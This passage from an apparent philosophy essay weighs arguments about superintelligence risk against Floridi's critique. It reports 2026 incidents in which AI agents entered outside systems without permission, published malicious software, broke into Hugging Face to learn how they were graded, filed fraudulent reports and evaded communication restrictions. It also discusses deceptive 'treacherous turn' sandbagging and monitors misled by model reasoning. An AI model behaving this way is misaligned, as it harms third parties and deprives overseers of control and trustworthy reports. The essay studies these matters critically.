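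Studies of AI-generated research ideas have had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that these ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in how models judged which ideas were worth pursuing and in how they carried ideas out.

These weaknesses support Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If people still have to choose the ideas or track down the hardest faults, automating everything else gives a large but limited speed-up. But the models have improved since, so the results may not hold for long. The results are also poor evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, because they measure what the models can do, not how much is left to discover.

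Computing power is another possible bottleneck. Better algorithms don't require smaller transistors or new factories, but researchers need computers to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. A million automated researchers would have to share that computing power.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains why judging results may be especially hard to automate. A system can generate any number of changes to itself, but it needs an independent check to tell which are improvements. In a board game the rules provide this check, and in mathematics a proof checker can. In open-ended research, the means of checking may have to improve along with the system. A system that relied on its own judgement could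 optimize a poor substitute for success, or assume a result was correct because it agreed with its existing views.

For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues think that AI progress may come in "growth spurts". AI should speed up work that a computer can score easily, such as making models run faster on existing chips, before it speeds up the design of new kinds of model. Some of that work has limited room for improvement. If the code that controls a chip already uses 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, no one can more than double its efficiency. Progress would then accelerate sharply for a while and slow down once the easy parts were finished, unless AI had learned to do the hard parts by then.

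## Is domination by machines more than a bare possibility?

Even a runaway in AI research would only produce very capable machines. Whether they would go on to dominate people, as the second dogma has it, depends on what they would try to do and whether anyone could stop them. Bostrom gave the best-known argument for expecting the worst. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, divides it into three premises:

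1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let it shape the future whatever anyone else wanted.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence and goals vary independently, like two axes at right angles.
3. Whatever its final goal, a superintelligence would probably adopt certain intermediate goals that are bad for people. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.

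A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The standard example is a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom sees no contradiction in a machine that knows more physics, economics and psychology than anyone alive and uses all that knowledge to make paperclips. More money, factories and metal would help, so the machine has a reason to acquire them. It would make fewer paperclips if somebody switched it off or changed its goal, so it also has a reason to prevent that. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose final goal is to prove theorems or cure a disease. Such a machine could be dangerous without hating people or fearing death, because people depend on resources it could use.

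The second premise is only that a superintelligence could have a harmful goal. This contradicts the young Yudkowsky, who thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to be moral, but it doesn't make harm likely. The third premise strengthens the case for danger, because if nearly every goal gives a machine a reason to seize resources, it can be dangerous without having a monstrous goal. But developers don't pick goals at random. If they could reliably build a machine whose main goal was to let its operators correct it, that machine would have a reason to let them switch it off.

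Much therefore depends on how well developers can control the goals that training produces, and people who worry about superintelligence disagree about this. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say that superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals", and they expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like present methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) finds most current language models "pretty well aligned". Given the choice, evhub would probably, though only narrowly, prefer what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection to what an average human would want. Yet evhub remains very worried about future systems.

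### The Four Horsemen and the teapot

Floridi objects mainly to the logic of the argument. He agrees that a superintelligence would mean deep trouble if one appeared. Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could" end the human race, and Floridi thinks he should have said "would". But this doesn't show that a superintelligence will appear. The Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse would bring even deeper trouble if they appeared, but that is no reason to expect them.

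This is correct, but a conditional can still matter if its first half has some probability. The chance that a superintelligence will dominate people is the chance that one arrives multiplied by the chance that it dominates them if it does. Floridi says that it "would", which puts the second chance close to 1. Anyone who agrees and thinks superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of arriving must therefore put the chance of domination at nearly 10 per cent. Planners can ignore the Horsemen because the chance that they arrive is negligible, and Floridi has to show that this is also true of superintelligence.

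He also concedes more than he needs to by granting that superintelligence would dominate people if it arrived. Kurzweil disputes this, since he expects superintelligence but denies that it would conquer people. Bostrom's premises are supposed to support the claim, and a critic who found a fault in them could reject it without showing that superintelligence will never arrive.

Floridi also objects to the word "could", which can mean that something is plausible or only that it involves no contradiction. A person who already feels unwell could be sick tomorrow in the first sense, while a relative nobody has heard of could have just died and left that person ten million dollars only in the second. Russell's unseen teapot is also possible only in the second sense, and Russell thought it would be nonsense to say that people have no right to doubt it because they can't disprove it. Floridi calls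 belief in the Singularity a case of "teapotism".

The comparison with Russell's teapot works against anyone who argues from possibility alone. It fits the present situation less well, because nobody in Russell's day was trying to put a teapot into orbit, whereas the leading AI companies openly say they intend to build machines that can do anything a human can do. Their efforts make the outcome worth investigating, but effort doesn't guarantee success, as the alchemists' attempts to make gold showed, so whether the outcome is likely has to be judged from the companies' results.

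In *If and Then* (2007), a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described how writers forget that they are speculating. They begin by supposing that a technology might become possible, then say that society would have to deal with its consequences. By the second half of the argument, readers are treating the supposition as something that will happen. A writer on AI can do this by starting with "if machines ever become superintelligent" and discussing, a few pages later, what "the superintelligence" will do with us.

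Nordmann criticizes a real habit, but the remedy is to state the "if" explicitly and say how probable it is. Engineers ask what would happen if a nuclear reactor lost its cooling, even when they don't expect it to. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also keeps its "if", although they plainly expect somebody to build the machine unless governments intervene. Nordmann also thought that speculative ethics wastes people's limited concern. That is a separate complaint, because even a probable danger can get too much attention.

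### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), think the argument makes a different mistake, which is to use "intelligence" in one sense in one premise and in another sense in the other. The same mistake occurs if someone reasons that feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, so feathers cannot be dark. Both premises sound true, but "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second.

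The claim that machines will surpass humans and escape their control concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have. Such intelligence lets people think about what they are doing, including whether their goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching a given goal. The two premises support the conclusion only if they use "intelligence" in the same sense, and Müller and Cannon argue that at least one of them is then false. A machine with general intelligence could reconsider whether to make paperclips, so its goals would not be independent of its intelligence. A machine with only instrumental intelligence would be limited to the task people had given it, and Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect it to outgrow human control. They grant that it could cause great damage if people designed or used it badly.

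Bostrom's defenders can answer that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises if it is broad. A machine that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion would be very hard to control whether or not it ever questioned its goals. If it did question them, it would need some standard to judge them by, and if its deepest standard was the number of paperclips, it would still conclude that paperclips were worth making.

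Müller and Cannon could reply that people sometimes change even their deepest values after reflection, so a more intelligent machine should be able to do so too. Danaher has some sympathy with a similar view. He thinks that if there are objective moral truths, more intelligent beings are more likely to discover them and act on them. But a being can discover a moral truth without acting on it, as Bostrom's clever and wicked humans show. Even if machines could revise their goals, people would still have to find out how the machines had revised them.

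A case from 2026 bears on this question a little. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that collected data from a government website without permission. Its written reasoning included the question of whether its actions were "ethical" several times, but it carried on. Floridi would say that the model did not understand the word. Whether or not he is right, the system produced the moral question without the answer governing what it did, which is possible according to Bostrom's thesis.

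### A machine that passes every test

Bostrom argues that a machine could behave well in repeated tests in a closed environment and still be dangerous once released. If it were planning a treacherous turn, it would recognize the tests and behave well until it was strong enough to strike. It might even fail some tests on purpose to look less capable than it was.

Danaher compares Bostrom's reasoning about superintelligence with a reply to the problem of evil, the argument that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. When a deer dies slowly in a forest fire that nobody sees, its suffering seems pointless, and the critic infers that it probably is. Sceptical theists reject this inference because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Bostrom likewise denies that we can infer from an AI's seemingly harmless behaviour that its goals are harmless, because a superintelligence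 may have plans that people can't detect. Both replies appeal to a superior mind to protect a belief, in God or in the danger of AI, from evidence against it.

Critics say that sceptical theism leads to moral paralysis. Someone who finds a child bleeding in the woods ought to help, but a sceptical theist has to allow that the child's suffering may serve some greater good. Danaher asks whether the treacherous turn has similar costs and finds two arguments that lead in opposite directions:

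- **Bostrom's idea is absurd.** If good behaviour proves nothing, a self-driving car may already be superintelligent and biding its time. David Hume pointed out that past sunrises do not logically guarantee another one, but people rightly go on expecting the sun to rise. They should go on trusting careful tests for the same reason.
- **Bostrom is not worried enough.** People really don't know how a superintelligence would reason. If they can't tell a safe machine from a patient enemy, they should stop all AI research now and hope that no existing machine has crossed the line.

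Danaher doesn't choose between them. He thinks the debate needs to settle how likely a scenario must be before people should act on it. On his reading, Bostrom ignores infinitesimal probabilities but thinks a risk of 5 or 10 per cent may be enough to act on when so much is at stake.

A numerical example shows how much either argument can establish. Suppose a new system has a 10 per cent chance of having harmful goals, and it takes a test that a harmless system always passes and a harmful one passes half the time. After one pass, the chance of harmful goals falls to about 5 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.95). After ten passes, if the tests are independent, it is about 1 in 9,000. But if a harmful system is clever enough to pass every time, the chance is still 10 per cent after a thousand passes.

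The possibility of a treacherous turn can make good behaviour in tests worthless as reassurance, but it doesn't make the danger greater than it was before the tests. If the chance that a self-driving car is plotting against people was negligible before, it stays negligible. This makes the argument much less absurd, but also a much weaker reason for immediate panic. The initial estimate of the danger has to come from other evidence, such as what kinds of behaviour training produces and what the system can do. Tests also remain useful for systems that are not yet good at deception.

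### What makes an earthquake a real risk

Floridi says that an earthquake "could" happen in Japan in a much stronger sense than a person could turn out to be the first immortal human. People know what causes earthquakes and have recorded many of them. Earthquakes also become about ten times rarer with each step up the magnitude scale, so a town that has had only small tremors can estimate its chance of a disastrous one.

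Bostrom's theses propose a cause of domination by machines. Observing recent systems can show whether parts of that cause are at work, for example whether models break rules to reach their goals, take resources that nobody gave them, or interfere with the people watching them. Such observations support the theses if they are more likely when the theses are true than when they are false. But nobody has a rule for calculating the chance of an AI catastrophe from the number of minor incidents.

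### The incidents of 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems without permission. Each began as an exercise in which a model had to find a secret on a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The seven runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other cases as severe.

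In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and real systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run and made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless in pursuing its task and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

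Two other models behaved somewhat better. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most replays. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In all four incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents, and no attempt to evade oversight.

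OpenAI's record is longer, with 19 cases published by mid-October. Forlini reports that most of them happened in May or June but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In the best-known incident, according to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. Anthropic's finding that its models did not coordinate therefore doesn't hold for the industry as a whole.

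| Step towards domination | What happened in 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines act against their developers' wishes | Models at both companies broke rules or ignored warnings | A lasting goal of the machine's own, as opposed to a task that people set |
| They take resources as a means to an end | An OpenAI model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it | Any attempt to build up resources beyond what the task needed |
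| They undermine the people watching them | An OpenAI model that graded other models tried to file fraudulent reports | A sustained plan to escape control |
| They gain power that nobody can take back | Nothing of the kind | The whole step |

The payment is a small example of instrumental convergence, because the model used money only to make a purchase that its task called for. This supports a modest form of Bostrom's third premise, but it is far from the open-ended pursuit of resources that he predicts.

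### Where the misbehaviour came from

The incidents also offer evidence about how training shapes goals. Developers train models by rewarding successful answers, and a model that cheats the scoring program gets the same reward as one that does the work. In an essay that Forlini quotes, Yoshua Bengio suggested that this had happened with OpenAI's agents, and that each undetected cheat had made further cheating more likely.

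Anthropic has some experimental evidence for this explanation. It built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and ran nine models on it. Eight were ordinary Claude models, and none attacked. The ninth was a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat, and it attacked in 38 per cent of its runs. A habit of cheating on scored tasks was apparently enough to cause the attacks, without anyone giving the model a wish to harm Hugging Face. This is roughly how believers expect training to produce goals that designers didn't want.

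But training can also reduce the problem. Anthropic gave one version of Mythos 5 extra practice at situations such as impossible tasks, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The version that the company released scored 4.1. Later models also behaved better. In a reconstruction of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm in about 80 per cent of runs, and its two successors in about 30 per cent. That rate is still high, but the successors did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

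These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training unavoidably produces wrong goals, at least in systems like today's. Bensinger and colleagues could answer that researchers have corrected only the faults they could see, and that a more capable system would hide its faults better.

The same assessment offers some support for that worry. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew the claim, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. A model's written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic tried one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the system accepted the story about a simulation and flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. It flagged about half when it was not given the model's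 written reasoning. Danaher's gap between seeming safe and being safe already causes trouble, even without a superintelligent deceiver.

### Failed control is not conquest

The incidents are direct evidence about whether developers can keep a system within the limits they set and notice when it crosses them. Both companies failed at this, and OpenAI learned of three of the June incidents only in August or September. Domination would require much more, because machines would have to hold power over people who knew what was happening and were trying to take it back. Losing control is a necessary step towards domination, so the incidents make it somewhat more credible. But they don't show that the rest will follow, because many harmless failures also involve a loss of control, and a system can be out of control without seeking power.

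Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, treat the incidents mainly as failures of security. They say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that a rogue agent is not catastrophic in itself. They would protect against specific dangers such an agent might cause, most urgently cyberattacks. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI's abilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

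A lapse in security explains how the agents were able to misbehave, but not why they did. Anthropic makes the same distinction, saying that the configuration error exposed a second failure in the models themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that good control prevents harm whatever the reason for the behaviour, and they think more spending on control would achieve more than the same spending on alignment. That seems sensible as long as control keeps up with the machines, which the two writers expect only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

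They are also reassured that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. If dangerous behaviour appears early, people have time to respond, and a sudden treacherous turn is less likely. But people can only study the incidents that somebody noticed, so the known cases will always make agents look worse at hiding than they are.

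### Unwilling or unable?

A machine may be safe because it has no wish to do harm or because it isn't able to. METR's evaluators found much better evidence for the second reason. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's assessment. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

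METR thought the present risk was low, so Bostrom's followers can't cite its judgement as evidence that machines are about to dominate people. But METR's reason applies only to machines of limited ability. When a system's safety depends on how capable it is, the danger is a matter of degree, and Floridi can't dismiss it by pointing out that a story can be consistent and still be crazy.

The limit may not last long, because METR found that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and might recognize tests more often.

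Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic has agreed to a separate METR investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents, with access to employees and a wider range of transcripts, initially for eight weeks.

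## Does the duty to prepare distract from present harms?

METR judged the present risk to be low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, which leaves open what people should do while those limits last. The third dogma Floridi attributes to Singularitarians is that people now living have a primary responsibility to prevent the Singularity or make it benign. He thinks this belief leads people to neglect those who are already suffering. Whether he is right depends on what the duty requires, and on facts about attention and money that researchers can check.

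### Prevent, shape or hasten

Floridi's wording combines two duties that often conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent superintelligence, so they ask governments to forbid the research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to shape superintelligence instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Someone who believes this may have a reason to build AI, which would put them in conflict with Yudkowsky and Soares.

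The early Singularitarians felt a duty to hasten the Singularity. Thorstad quotes Yudkowsky's 2001 declaration that reaching it as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life". Amodei still feels some of that urgency. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) describes losing his father to a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delaying AI would also lead to deaths that it could have prevented.

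### A small chance of a vast loss

The usual argument for preparing rests on expected value, the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of human extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths. By this reckoning, this risk is worse than a disaster certain to kill one million people.

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. He wants a slogan for this principle. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic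 failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100.

For a danger to everyone alive, Price suggests a far stricter limit, borrowed from commercial aviation, of about one serious accident in ten million flights. A one-in-ten-million chance of extinction still amounts to 800 expected deaths. The comparison is loose because a "flight" could correspond to one AI model, one year or the whole history of the technology. But Price needs only to show that people who dismiss the danger must be extremely sure they are right. Criminal courts likewise put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

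This supports a weaker duty than the one in the dogma. People can monitor a danger without making it a primary responsibility of their generation.

How much good people can do about a danger also depends on more than its size. Suppose a donor can either pay for wells that are certain to save 1,000 lives or give the same money to research on AI safety. The research saves 8,000 lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, but only 80 if it lowers it by one in 100 million. Nobody can measure differences that small, and the research might even raise the risk, as Yudkowsky's early designs would have done.

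Thorstad gives a reason to wait. If the danger is distant, later generations will know more about it, and they may be richer and have fewer urgent problems, such as extreme poverty. Safety methods developed for today's systems may also be useless for later ones, just as methods for older rule-based programs would be of little use now. Price answers that early decisions about a technology can limit later choices. Both points are reasonable, but Thorstad's is much weaker if the danger is only a few years away.

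### A stake for every vampire

Floridi has heard people at specialist conferences say that it is better to be safe than sorry. He replies that, by that logic, they should always carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire.

Philosophers discuss a similar objection under the name "Pascal's mugging", which Yudkowsky coined in 2007. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill an enormous number of people by magic if you refuse. You are almost certain this is a lie, but however small a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name enough victims that the expected loss from refusing exceeds the value of your wallet. If you always acted to minimize expected loss, anyone who could invent a big enough disaster could exploit you.

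Price concedes that the worry is reasonable, and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he denies that the objection applies to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent if AI reached human-level intelligence. Pascal's mugging is a good objection to people who want to act on a chance they admit is minute, but 5 per cent of eight billion people is 400 million, so this argument doesn't need an absurdly large number of victims to make up for a tiny probability.

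The 5 per cent is only an opinion, however. Price points out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. But they had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Floridi adds that experts often predict badly, and mentions Bill Gates's forecast in 2004 that spam would be solved within two years. That is a reason to distrust experts who promise safety as well as those who predict disaster. It leaves the probability uncertain, but does not show that it is negligible, as the probability of vampires is.

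### A rich-world preoccupation

Floridi used to find Singularitarianism funny, but by 2022 he considered it "irresponsibly distracting", a worry of people in wealthy societies who forget the evils that already oppress humanity. He cited a 2019 report by UNICEF and the World Health Organization, which found that 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water, 4.2 billion lacked safely managed sanitation, and 3 billion lacked basic handwashing facilities. Floridi called climate change the biggest existential threat, a description Musk had given to AI. In his 2024 interview, he called the lack of clean water for 800 million people an existential risk.

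These figures show how much suffering there is, but not that fear of AI adds to it. A concern is a distraction only if it uses attention, money or political effort that would otherwise have gone to something better. Rich countries neglected water and sanitation long before most of their citizens had heard of superintelligence, and they might continue to do so if everyone forgot about it.

Floridi also says it is immoral to speculate about "Hollywood scenarios" while so many people lack water. Taken literally, this would make many other pursuits immoral, including most philosophy. A more modest version is that people should deal with the worst problems first, but that brings back the question of how to compare a certain harm with an uncertain one.

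### What alarming headlines do to readers

The best evidence about attention comes from three online experiments that the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments included 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to human survival. Another group read about immediate harms, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

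The participants then rated various harms by whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how serious they would be. If existential warnings distract people, the group that read them should have cared less about immediate harms than the control group did.

| Rating | Experiment | Change after reading existential headlines |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | February | Up 0.28 |
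| | June | Up 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | February | Up 0.18 |
| | June | Up 0.12, not statistically reliable |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | Down 0.42, a borderline result |
| | June | Up 0.11, not statistically reliable |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which didn't recur in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, so a few borderline results are likely to be flukes. In June, all the groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

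This is good evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them indifferent to bias or job losses, at least in the short term. It is weaker evidence about effects over months, or about how people vote and donate. It also doesn't show what happens when editors have to choose between stories. Some participants saw existential headlines and others saw none, but a newspaper that prints a story about extinction may leave out one about a biased hiring program, so that its readers never hear of the program.

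Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy organizations and want the public to worry about advanced AI, tested messages on 1,063 people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that concern about AI rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. If these findings are right, people who fear superintelligence have a practical reason to talk about present harms more often.

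The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the Zurich result and says people should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. That goes too far, because donors have to divide limited money between causes, even though readers can take on a new worry without giving up an old one.

### Where the money went

Thorstad says that the singularity hypothesis contributed to a shift in charitable giving from global health and development to longtermist causes, which aim to protect the distant future. He says it did so through effective altruism, a movement that tries to make charitable gifts do as much good as possible. He promises to show this in his closing section, but that section contains no funding figures. According to the notes to a podcast interview with him, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, such arguments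 have redirected "hundreds of millions in funding away from proven interventions".

Suppose the research received $300 million, and that a good health charity can save a life for $5,000. The money could then have saved 60,000 people. That would be a lot of lives to give up for research whose benefits nobody can measure, though someone who believed the 5 per cent estimate might still choose to fund it.

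Spending on AI safety could rise without taking money from other causes, because the money could be new. To show that donors redirected money, one would have to know what they would otherwise have done with it. A good test would compare the same donors' gifts to health charities before and after they became interested in AI.

The philosopher Alice Crary, a severe critic of effective altruism, gives a history that makes this harder to establish. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a lecture delivered on 17 April, Crary (2026) disputes the usual story that effective altruists began with global poverty and turned to AI later. She says the movement grew partly out of Yudkowsky's online community, where the philosopher Toby Ord was active by 2009, and owes its skill at raising money to its AI connections. If so, some of its donors may have been attracted by its work on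 AI, and those connections may even have brought money to global health. She also reports that Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $650 million in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks. That gift came at the expense of the poor only if Buterin would otherwise have given the money to them.

### Cover for the companies

Crary objects that longtermism makes building AGI look like charity. She quotes Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." In 2022 Musk also linked to Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" as probably the most important ever written. In it, Bostrom argues that filling space with happy people would be so valuable that reducing threats to such a future should be humanity's top moral priority. If enough digital descendants will live for billions of years, a slight improvement in their prospects seems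 to outweigh almost any harm to people alive today. Crary thinks this reasoning has excused AI companies from answering for biased algorithms, exploited workers, lost privacy and heavy energy use.

She objects that longtermists add up well-being from an abstract point of view, which commits them to preferring an enormous population with barely tolerable lives to a smaller one that lives well. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. She also objects that longtermists overlook injustices that people can recognize only if they know the history of the institutions involved. She argues that forecasts of digital happiness don't justify neglecting the harms AI is causing now.

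This is a strong objection to anyone who uses Bostrom's calculations to defend a company. It doesn't affect Price's argument, which depends only on the eight billion people alive today and requires no view about digital descendants. The charge of giving companies cover also fits some duties better than others. A duty to hasten AGI gives them an excuse to build it, and so does a duty to shape it if only its builders can do the shaping. But a duty to prevent AGI counts against building it, and Yudkowsky, whom Crary mentions as the extreme case of people who fear AGI, wants to close the companies' main line of research.

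She also says that people who worry about rogue AGI often try to block regulation of anything else. This would be the most harmful form of distraction, but she supports the claim with a quotation rather than a record of votes or lobbying. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI that screens applicants for jobs and loans, and it also requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The two causes can therefore succeed together, though one law can't prove that they never compete for legislators' time.

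### Preparing for a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered the main rival policy in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI, and that its largest effects will take decades because companies, schools and governments are slow to reorganize their work around a new invention. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

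"AI as Normal Technology" recommends a policy of resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm from any source. It favours better defences against cyberattacks, public reporting of accidents, protection for whistleblowers and more research into how people use AI. It opposes nonproliferation, a policy of keeping the most powerful models in a few trusted hands. If AI is a normal technology, nonproliferation would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies whose failure could affect everyone.

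This is a better answer to "better safe than sorry" than Floridi's vampire example, because it shows that precautions can do harm. Carrying a wooden stake is almost no trouble, but restricting a technology that everyone uses could do great harm. The two writers also doubt that governments can simply compromise between their view and the fear of superintelligence, since a measure that helps if one view is correct may be harmful if the other is.

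The policies still overlap a good deal. A hospital that repairs its software is safer from criminals today and would be safer from a rogue AI agent later, so the money isn't wasted if superintelligence never comes. Kapoor and Narayanan kept their policy after the incidents of 2026, but AI has improved at cybersecurity faster than they expected, so the policy has to work sooner. If Yudkowsky is right, the policy will not be enough, because no ordinary defence would hold against a machine far more capable than everyone who maintained that defence.

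### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has acted on the third dogma at some disadvantage to itself. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects.

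Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In July, 1,386 employees of such companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

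The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimates that delaying the training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research, which produces most of the progress, continues during the delay.

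Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

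| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
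| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

All of these figures depend on one uncertain model of how AI will speed up its own development, and they are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared that earlier proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and that the driver ought to stop. Lifland also wants a pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

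The estimate of two to three days covers only the delay in dangerous capabilities. Amodei's stated purpose was to make the next model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of work by a larger team might achieve that even without delaying those capabilities. Better alignment and security would also help with present problems, such as the break-ins by AI agents earlier in the year.

The case counts slightly against Floridi's charge, because Anthropic took the extra staff from teams that make models more capable, not from work on clean water. The delay is most likely to hurt patients waiting for the cures that Amodei expects. But if dangerous capabilities and cures depend on the same progress, a measure that postpones the danger by two or three days should postpone the cures by about as much.

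## How did the belief reach the AI industry, and who gains from it?

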